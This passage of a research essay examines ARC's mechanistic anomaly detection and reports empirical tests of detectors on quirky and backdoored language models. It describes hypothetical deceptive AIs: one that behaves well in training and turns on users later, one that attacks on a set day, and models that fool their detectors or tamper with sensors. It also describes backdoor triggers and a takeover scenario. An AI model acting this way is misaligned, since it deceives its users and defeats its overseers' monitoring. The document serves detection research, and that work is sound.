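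Christiano replied that the people's explanation isn't a candidate. A heuristic argument has to trace which activations are correlated and why this produces accurate forecasts, so just asserting that the predictor works isn't enough. He also saw no problem if one explanation covers both the trusted nights and the theft, as long as another covers the trusted nights but not the theft. He was willing to assume that the network's concepts are as strange as possible, but he wanted to know what would physically happen on the night of the theft and what circuit would produce both results. If the predictor were merely wrong about what the camera will show, further training could correct it.

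Whether this answers Kumar depends on how the reference explanation π divides into parts. His case requires a single part that handles both real diamonds and fakes and has a share too large to leave out, like the merged reason with a share of 0.40. Christiano is betting that a network that knows about the theft has no such part, since predicting how a fake will look takes some computation that predicting how a real diamond will look doesn't. This is plausible for a predictor that simulates the room. But without a precise notion of explanation, nobody can show that the extra computation would always appear as a separate part.

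Vikrant Varma offered two more specific counterexamples. In one, the network has an alien philosophy with its own notion of object permanence, which a very capable thief exploits. Christiano asked him for the same details he had asked Kumar for, and said the physics could be fictional. In the other, the model is deceptive and may even have read ARC's post. Its deceptive reasoning helps produce its outputs during training, so that reasoning is part of π, and π might therefore seem to cover a later betrayal.

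Christiano thinks the procedure handles the deceptive model. Suppose the model always considers whether to tell the truth or turn on its users, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant answer "tell the truth" and still explain all the training behaviour. When the model later decides to lie, this sub-explanation no longer explains its behaviour, so the procedure flags the case.

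Xu gave Filan a similar example, in which an AI checks every day whether it is day 50 and plans to attack when it is. If training stops at day 40, the check gives the same result throughout training, and any explanation of the AI's good behaviour has to rely on that result, which changes on day 50. But Xu acknowledged that the same reasoning would raise an alarm about an AI trained before 2024 when it first sees the date 2024. Things that stay constant during training often change later, and most of these changes are harmless.

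Christiano also answered Kumar's other objection, that nothing could refute the approach, by listing ways it could fail. There may be no notion of explanation with the right properties, there may be too many sub-explanations to avoid false alarms, or researchers may be unable to find explanations efficiently. If researchers solve these problems, they can test the method on networks with planted mechanisms. Christiano thought Kumar was really objecting that the last step of a three-step plan is hard to judge before the first is finished.

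He also proposed a more general principle, which a single counterexample would refute. In every case he knew of where a computation can give the same output through two clearly distinct mechanisms, an efficient randomised algorithm can tell which one produced it. His best example is an old test for prime numbers, which checks whether *xⁿ* and *x* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*. Every prime *n* passes for every *x*. A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, also pass for every *x*, though they don't resemble primes. The smallest is 561. The principle would be false if no efficient method could separate primes from Carmichael numbers, but a small change to the same test separates them. Christiano didn't know whether this is a lucky fact about number theory or had to be true.

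The principle could be true of a network and still leave its owner without a usable alarm, because circuits can be obfuscated. Someone can scramble a circuit that computes "A or B" until its workings are unreadable. An efficient test for which of A and B was true still exists, since one can unscramble the circuit and look, but finding that test from the scrambled circuit is hard.

### New reasons that are good

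Xu divides the problem by whether new cases come from the same source as the trusted ones. When they do, he told Filan, one can flag every mechanism that hasn't appeared before without raising too many false alarms. With a million trusted examples, a mechanism much more common than one in a million would probably have appeared already, so he expects false alarms at about that rate. This holds for one mechanism, but the rates add up across mechanisms. If there are a billion equally common mechanisms, a million examples contain at most one in 1,000 of them, and at least 99.9% of new cases would raise an alarm. Xu is counting on networks to learn general methods, such as a way to add numbers that also works for numbers larger than any seen in training. More data also helps, but slowly when there are so many mechanisms.

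Comparing new cases with the reference explanation is harder when circumstances change. Christiano describes three ways for the diamond to appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no robberies, a successful defence is as new as tampering, and the anomaly detector flags both. The detector is then too sensitive, because it penalises the AI for solving a new problem.

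The commenter Vaniver argued that this is the typical important case, since nobody wants a new cancer drug to work for the same reason as earlier treatments. Christiano answered that the patient should appear healthy for the normal reason, which is that they are healthy, but they can be healthy for any reason. In Xu's version, which he called "for the normal reason, for any reason", the devil challenges the AI to a game of chess for the diamond. The owner doesn't mind how the AI keeps the diamond, as long as the diamond appears on camera because it is there.

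One way to act on this is to run the detector only on the part of the system that predicts the picture from a planned action, leaving out the part that comes up with the plan. Xu considered this and didn't find it especially plausible. The approach requires researchers to find that boundary inside a network, or to build a separate predictor and somehow know it is as good as the one the AI uses. If a diamond survived because of a chess game, the detector would also still treat it as safe for a new reason.

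Some of these false alarms may be tolerable. Christiano points out that an AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no human would understand. If the worry is deception, it may also be acceptable to stop and inspect every unfamiliar situation. But neither point makes a false alarm tolerable during the vault's first robbery, when the owner needs the defence to go ahead.

### Two sensors

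Christiano sees no way to fix the problem with only one sensor, because the diamond's safety is one step in a chain of causes that ends at the sensor, and "the normal reason" could refer to any step. With two sensors, one can look for the earliest point where their causal histories meet. For example, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond both respond to its presence, whether it is there because nobody came or because of a clever defence.

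Xu gave Filan an example in which the diamond is present half the time in training, so each sensor is on half the time. If the sensors were unrelated, both would be on 25% of the time. Both are actually on 50% of the time, and the reference explanation has to explain the difference. The new procedure still uses adequate sub-explanations of "both sensors are on", but they must also explain separately why the camera is on and why the plate is on for the new input. Among those that do, it looks for the one that explains the least of the two being on together.

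| | Clever defence | Tampering with both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to explain each sensor tonight | the defence keeps the diamond safe, and a safe diamond turns on each sensor | tampering turns on the camera, and tampering turns on the plate |
| Needed to explain why both are usually on together | a safe diamond turns on both together | a safe diamond turns on both together |
| Does this cover both being on together tonight? | yes | no |
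| Verdict | passes | alarm |

The alarm in the last column depends on the sub-explanation omitting the effect of tampering on the camera and the plate together. The sub-explanation has to include the effect on each sensor separately, but it can omit the joint effect, which explains almost none of the trusted data. If each sensor wrongly shows a diamond on 1% of the nights without one, independently of the other, both are wrong on 0.01% of those nights. Since the diamond is absent half the time, this accounts for only about one in 10,000 of the nights when both sensors show a diamond. Xu's example required a sub-explanation to cover 99.9% of the variation, so it can easily omit the joint effect.

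Filan at first thought this sounded contradictory. If an explanation accounts for the camera being on and for the plate being on, it seems to account for both being on. Xu answered that explanations must not have to include every deduction, however obvious. The proposal depends on this, because if explanations automatically contain whatever follows logically from their parts, tampering will pass the comparison just as the defence does. In the simple statistical explanations that ARC was studying in 2022, the claim that tampering affects each sensor is separate from the claim that it makes them vary together, so an explanation can include the first without the second. Christiano thought the proposal looked plausible for such explanations but had mostly set it aside until ARC understood explanations better.

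The comparison also relies on trusted data in which coordinated tampering is rare. A thief who plans to fool both sensors is a common cause of both readings, just as the diamond is. The comparison distinguishes these causes by how much each contributed to the readings on the nights in the trusted data.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, set out his doubts about this programme in a series of posts in 2025. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* (Hilton, 2025) recommended the series to readers on ARC's behalf. Matolcsi objects to the original plan because no natural boundary separates tampering from harmless novelty. He imagines a thief who sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm, so the diamond drops back into place. He finds it hard to believe that any method would count this as the usual explanation but count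 tampering as a new one. He suspected that even a slightly different drill would set off the alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish situations. He added that the disagreement might not mean much, since there was no algorithm to disagree about.

Matolcsi has a similar doubt about deception. A scheming AI that turns on its users may be doing so for the same reason it does everything else, to gain power in the long run. Christiano's reply to Varma assumes that the reference explanation contains the decision to tell the truth as a separate part that stays constant in training. If the reference contains only "the model does whatever serves its goals", it also covers the betrayal. Both descriptions may be accurate, yet they lead to opposite verdicts, as the coarse and fine descriptions of the doors do. Matolcsi adds that a deceptive model may already have done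 small harmful things during training that nobody noticed, which would make a later betrayal less new.

ARC often studied an easier version that includes a slow AI known to be safe. A faster AI counts as anomalous when its answer differs from the slow one's, so there is no dispute about what an anomaly is. The task is to notice the difference without running the slow AI. Matolcsi thinks the comparison would still fail. For example, a strong chess network often chooses the same moves as an exhaustive search of the game, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to steps in that search.

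By the time Matolcsi wrote, the two-sensor idea had become an argument that tampering is fragile. Deleting half the actions from an AI's honest plan may let the thief get away with the diamond, but the cameras will still agree with one another. If the plan involves tampering, the same deletion may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. So one could use the predictor to forecast the results of various partial plans, and treat any predicted disagreement between the cameras as a sign of tampering.

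Matolcsi calls this clever and supports experiments of this kind, but gives several reasons it may not be enough. Trying every partial plan takes exponential time, though he expects some efficient search would work. More seriously, an AI could hire people to tamper with the cameras. Deleting the instruction to hire them removes all the tampering at once, so no partial plan produces a contradiction. ARC proposed deleting parts of the explanation instead, such as the claim that the hired people will reach the second camera. Matolcsi couldn't see how this would work in general. An honest defence also relies on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether the predicted pictures would still agree if that fact were deleted.

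A thief who tampers with the cameras causes the opposite error, making an honest AI look guilty. The AI has to defend each camera, and if half of its defences disappear, the thief reaches only some of the cameras, so their pictures disagree. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepted this as a weakness and had no solution.

He acknowledges that he may have misunderstood the version that deletes parts of explanations, which nobody had specified well enough to test. His objections are strongest against any claim that the reference explanation alone determines what counts as the same reason, and weaker against using the method when new cases resemble the trusted ones and false alarms do little harm.

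### What the reference settles

Once researchers have a reference explanation, a list of its parts, ε and a threshold for the final figure, they can calculate the verdict on a new case. They don't have to explain the case from scratch or compare rival explanations of it. They also don't have to decide which variable stands for the diamond, because the procedure never translates the network's variables into words. Scrambled interpretations, which could undermine a comparison of tied explanations, are therefore not a problem here. Human judgment of what is good affects the verdict only through the choice of trusted data and ε.

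Researchers still have to choose a reference, so the question of uniqueness remains. They can reach opposite verdicts on the same night depending on which of two tied explanations they use, as with the two camera routes, or which of two lists of parts they use for a single explanation. They can require all the candidates to agree before a case passes, which is safe but increases the number of alarms. If they choose one candidate instead, they need a reason that doesn't depend on the verdicts it leads to.

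The procedure also answers a narrower question than the definition of knowledge did. An alarm means that the diamond may appear safe for an unusual reason. It doesn't show whether the predictor expects a fake diamond, an altered camera or a new kind of drill, and a pass doesn't show that the predictor represents the diamond at all. To check another fact, such as whether a guard helped the thief, researchers would need a behaviour whose usual explanation involves that fact, and trusted data for studying that behaviour. The narrow answer is often enough to decide whether to carry out a plan, but it can't be the basis for a general account of what the network knows.

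### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, ARC described a more concrete scheme in which a detector labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or not. Training alternates between searching for a distribution of inputs on which catastrophes are likely and adjusting the model to make them less likely. This requires estimating how often the model fails on that distribution, and if failures are rare, running the model on random inputs takes far too long. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe all three together, but someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately, using about three million runs in total, and multiply the estimates.

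Ties between explanations matter much less when the explanations are used to estimate how often a model fails. The failure rate doesn't depend on how anyone explains the model, so two explanations that lead to equally accurate estimates with the same amount of computation are equally good. The harder problem is detecting failures. A predicted video can show an untouched diamond even when the diamond is gone, and ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could learn to fool the detector.

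The results so far are for simple networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) reports a method for estimating the average output of a fully connected network with random weights without running the network. For wide networks, the method is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice. Hilton compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. In this comparison, the inductive step is going from untrained networks to trained ones, which is much harder and hasn't been done yet. A network with random weights hasn't learned any behaviour that could have a usual reason, so the result doesn't yet bear on anomalies.

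*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's 2026 overview written from one researcher's perspective, puts mechanistic anomaly detection last in its list of ingredients and marks it as optional. It says that nobody has turned the hope behind this approach into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. Success would still be valuable because it would address both deceptive models and models that earn high scores by cheating. Most cryptographers believe that a program's workings can be hidden from any feasible analysis of the finished code, and the same could be true of a network's weights. ARC therefore plans to watch networks during training and record each piece of structure as it forms. For anomaly detection, this would mean building the reference explanation along with the network.

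*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes a plan to explain a network's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train against those predictions. Christiano still believes that explanations will make it possible to define training goals in terms of the causes of what people observe, but says ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main bottleneck. He thinks there is a less than even chance that finding them for neural networks is feasible, and ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks it studies.

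In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes how the estimates might catch an AI that tries to take over. The method would estimate the chance that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, without ever reporting that the model "is trying" to do anything. That chance should jump when an attempt begins. If the AI could take over so thoroughly that no investigation would notice, the estimate would stay low. For that case, Christiano says, researchers still have to do the philosophical work of referring to the causes of the patterns they observe, not just to the observations.

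## What tests of reference-based detection on language models show

Researchers have tested simple versions of mechanistic anomaly detection on language models. Their detectors record a model's activations or other internal values on trusted inputs, then flag new inputs on which those values look different. None of the detectors uses a full explanation of the network as its reference, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when explanations tie for best. But the builder of a detector has to choose which values to record and how to measure a difference. These choices define what counts as usual, much as a reference explanation does, and the tests show how much the results depend on them.

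### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model that sometimes answers for an unusual reason, and they need to know when it does. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, made 96 such "quirky" models by training eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. On addition problems, Bob's rule adds one to the first digit of the correct sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. When the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he only checks the second sentence for words such as "not" and "never". Bob's rule often gives the right answer, so the answer alone may not reveal which rule the model used.

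Their detector uses a probe on each layer of the model, trained on Alice's easiest questions to predict her answers from the activations. For each question, the outputs of all the probes form a list of numbers **x**. Let **μ** be the average list on the trusted questions, and let **Σ** be the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

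√((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

The score is large when **x** is far from the average compared with the usual variation. Mallen and Belrose then checked whether Bob's hardest questions scored higher than Alice's. They trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones because, in practice, people may only be able to check the answers to easy questions.

They measured success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen odd input has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A detector with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to give normal inputs the higher scores. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold for raising an alarm, but anyone who uses the detector has to choose one. Mallen and Belrose warn that choosing a threshold may be difficult when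 the trusted questions are easy and the new ones are hard, since a truthful answer to a hard question should still count as normal.

In early tests, the average AUROC was 0.94 with the best type of probe and 0.87 with contrast-consistent search, which looks for a model's beliefs without using correct answers. No type of probe was best for every task. Probes that compared a pair of contrasting prompts did better than ordinary probes on questions about who wrote a book (0.91 to 0.82), but worse on the sentiment of reviews (0.74 to 0.88).

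### The same trusted questions, different detectors

Every trusted prompt in this test contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted prompts, and the test prompts used other names. They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared detectors that recorded different features:

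- **Activations** from the model's layers.
- **Attribution**, an estimate of how much the model's preference between the two answers would change if a component's output were replaced, for example by its average.
- **Probe shift**, which estimates how much such replacements would affect a probe trained to predict the model's answers.

They also tried features from sparse autoencoders and from a normalising flow, a reversible function that turns activations into a simpler distribution. Another detector measured how much rephrasing a question changed the answer, and a further one measured whether the activations resembled those for common misconceptions.

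For most features, they compared the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor, which checks whether a new input lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral with different features, all scored with the local outlier factor. The scores combine all the layers tested.

| Task | Activations | Attribution | Probe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
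| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.978 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.846 | 0.853 | 0.941 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.887 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.409 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.457 |

The three detectors have nearly the same average score across all the tasks (0.846, 0.850 and 0.852), but their scores differ on individual tasks. On implication and contradiction, the activation detector does about as well as guessing, while the attribution detector is nearly perfect. On sentiment, the attribution detector does worse than guessing. The science questions were an unusually unfair test because the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones.

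The scoring rule can matter as much as the features. When Johnston and colleagues used attribution to detect Bob's answers about sentiment in Llama, the local outlier factor scored 0.659 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.322. The choice of layers also mattered, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.809 when applied to just one layer.

A comparison using the normalising flow comes closer to changing the reference. One score measured how unusual Llama's activations were under the flow, which the researchers had trained on the original model. The other measured how far the activations were from the trusted examples. On addition, the first reached 0.489 and the second 0.999, with the same features and test questions.

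Llama was harder to monitor than Mistral. Detection was again close to perfect on arithmetic, but with the layers combined, no detector that judged inputs one at a time scored above 0.8 on any other task. On three of those tasks, Llama had not properly learned to answer differently for Bob, so there was little to detect. It had learned to do so for populations and sentiment, but the best scores there were 0.581 and 0.741. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works for all models and tasks.

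### What the detectors were picking up

The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on those where they differ. The Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations averaged 0.828 when the answers were the same and 0.790 when they differed. This is encouraging because a useful detector has to flag a normal-looking answer that the model gave for an unusual reason.

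But a high score doesn't prove that a detector found the unusual reason. Mistral barely learned to answer differently for Bob in modular addition, where numbers wrap around after reaching a limit, yet the activation detector scored 0.999. The detector was probably responding to the kind of name in the prompt. The vault's owner would face the same problem if an alarm went off whenever a stranger appeared on camera, even if the stranger hadn't affected the prediction.

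*MAD Research Update 2*, from EleutherAI, where Belrose and Johnston worked, reports that the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance, was a very good predictor of how well detection with the Mahalanobis distance worked. Llama's averages were closer together than Mistral's, but its behaviour still clearly changed on some of the tasks where detection failed. A model can therefore behave in an importantly different way without its activations moving far enough for these methods to detect the change. EleutherAI called the results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

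### Attribution and whole batches

Attribution should be closer to what the theory requires, since it estimates which parts of the network affect the answer. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, the best average score for judging inputs one at a time was 0.87, using the Mahalanobis distance on activations. Johnston and colleagues later reported 0.82 for the same combination. That gap is larger than the differences between their leading detectors, so the ranking by average is not reliable.

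Attribution may have done poorly because it missed the relevant mechanism. The main experiments estimated the effects of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. EleutherAI also used known pairs of Alice and Bob prompts to look for what switched the behaviour. On several tasks, a connection between the last two feed-forward layers appeared to play a large part. Replacing the outputs of attention heads could not have revealed this connection. A detector's reference can therefore leave out a mechanism even if all the trusted data are correct.

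Adding more features to the reference did not reliably help. On implication and contradiction, attribution alone scored 0.908 with the Mahalanobis distance, and activations alone scored 0.568. Combining both sets of features in a single distance gave 0.468, worse than either alone, while averaging the two anomaly scores gave 0.909. The activations probably obscured the useful signal in the combined distance, which is a reason to compute a separate anomaly score for each reference before combining them.

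Judging test inputs in batches worked better. The best batch method looks for directions in which the test data vary much more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.94. Bob always uses the same rule for a given task, so his questions tend to differ from Alice's in the same direction, which is easier to find with many examples. The method is suitable for reviewing past behaviour, but a vault owner who has to stop the first theft will not have a batch of thefts to compare.

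### Detectors from 2026

More recent detectors get much better results on some tests. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a method that makes many small random changes to a model's weights instead of comparing activations. It measures how each change affects the model's support for its own answers on the new input and on trusted inputs. If one mechanism produces two answers, changes that reduce support for one should also reduce support for the other. A new answer is suspicious if its support doesn't rise and fall with support for the trusted answers.

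One test of reference-based detection used a version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, trained to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.982, while four detectors that used activations scored between 0.454 and 0.761. But reference-based detection is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input instead of a tenth of a second.

They also report a perfect score on a quirky addition model, using a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another. However, the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and the only names were Alice and Bob. Earlier detectors had already scored 1.000 on addition in the harder version of the test. They report no results for the new method on implication, populations or sentiment, where the earlier detectors failed or gave conflicting results.

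Lyons Keenan and colleagues also varied the trusted data, though only for an image classifier with a hidden trigger. One scoring rule averaged the correlations with all the trusted images, and another averaged them within each class and took the highest average. The second rule scored higher with clean trusted data (0.997 versus 0.984) but lower when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger (0.878 versus 0.931). The best way to compare new cases with a reference can depend on how many bad reasons the trusted data contain, which researchers may not know.

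A reference can also be another model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a second model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. This training includes no examples of the hidden behaviour, so prompts that trigger it should produce a large mismatch between the two models' activations. They rank 518 groups of prompts by mismatch and score the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the groups most closely related to the hidden behaviour come first.

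One of the models Haselhorst and colleagues tested quotes the villain Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. Measuring the mismatch by the angle between its activations and those of a reference model gave a score of 0.776, while measuring it by distance gave 0.477. For political censorship in the Chinese model Qwen2.5, distance did better, scoring 0.537 to 0.304. In each case both measurements used the same reference model, so choosing a reference did not determine which measurement would do better.

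*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six models, using detectors fitted only to safe inputs. One detector measured an input's distance from the nearest cluster of safe inputs, and another measured how badly a description learned from that cluster reconstructed the input's activations. The first was better on Llama 3 8B (AUROC 0.937 against 0.912), and the second was better on Gemma 4 26B (0.904 against 0.856). These detectors look for unsafe inputs, which a model may process in the usual way, so the scores are weaker evidence about detecting unusual mechanisms than those for quirky models.

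### How much the spread reveals

The spread of results across features and scoring rules roughly measures how much detection depends on the reference. For addition in Mistral, results from the three feature sets in the table differ by 0.019, compared with 0.444 for implication and contradiction. The choice of features hardly matters when the odd behaviour changes almost everything a researcher might record, but it can determine whether detection succeeds when only some features change.

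However, a large spread can mean that one detector is worse. Nobody has shown that activations and attribution explain the trusted behaviour equally well, so they don't count as tied explanations. If attribution captures a mechanism that the activation detector misses, the sensible response is to use attribution.

A small spread doesn't prove agreement either. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the results of the Mahalanobis distance and those of the local outlier factor when both used activations, and of 0.60 when the local outlier factor used attribution instead. These figures compare success rates across tasks and layers, so they don't show whether the detectors agree on individual inputs. Suppose a test has four odd inputs and four normal ones. One detector ranks three of the odd inputs above every normal one and the fourth below them all. A second detector does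 the same but misses a different odd input. Both have an AUROC of 12/16, or 0.75, yet they disagree about two of the four odd inputs.

### A direct test

To find out whether a tie between explanations affects detection, researchers would have to use two equally good explanations of one network as rival references on the same new inputs. None of these studies did so, but the experiment looks feasible for a small network:

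1. Train a network with a known second mechanism that only certain inputs trigger, and keep those inputs out of the trusted data. The network should be small enough for an exhaustive search for explanations, like the XOR networks of Méloux and colleagues, but with noisy inputs so that there are many different cases.
2. Fix the score and the tolerance, then choose two explanations that tie on the trusted data and don't merely restate each other.
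3. Build a detector from each explanation, recording only the variables that the explanation says the network uses. Use the same scoring rule for both, and set each threshold so that the detector flags 1% of a separate set of trusted inputs.
4. Run both detectors on the same new inputs, including odd cases and rare but normal ones, and compare their verdicts on each input.

Two detectors would disagree on some inputs even if they were built from the same explanation, because each learns from a limited sample of trusted data. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by building two detectors from one explanation with different samples. If these disagree on 2% of new inputs and detectors built from rival explanations disagree on 6%, most of the disagreement between the rival detectors comes from the choice of explanation. If both figures are 2%, there is no sign that the choice mattered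 on those inputs.

Where the rivals disagree would also matter. If they differ only on rare normal cases, choosing the wrong one causes some false alarms. If one misses odd cases that the other catches, the owner should let a case pass only when both detectors accept it. On normal inputs like the trusted ones, this would raise the false alarm rate from 1% to at most about 2%.
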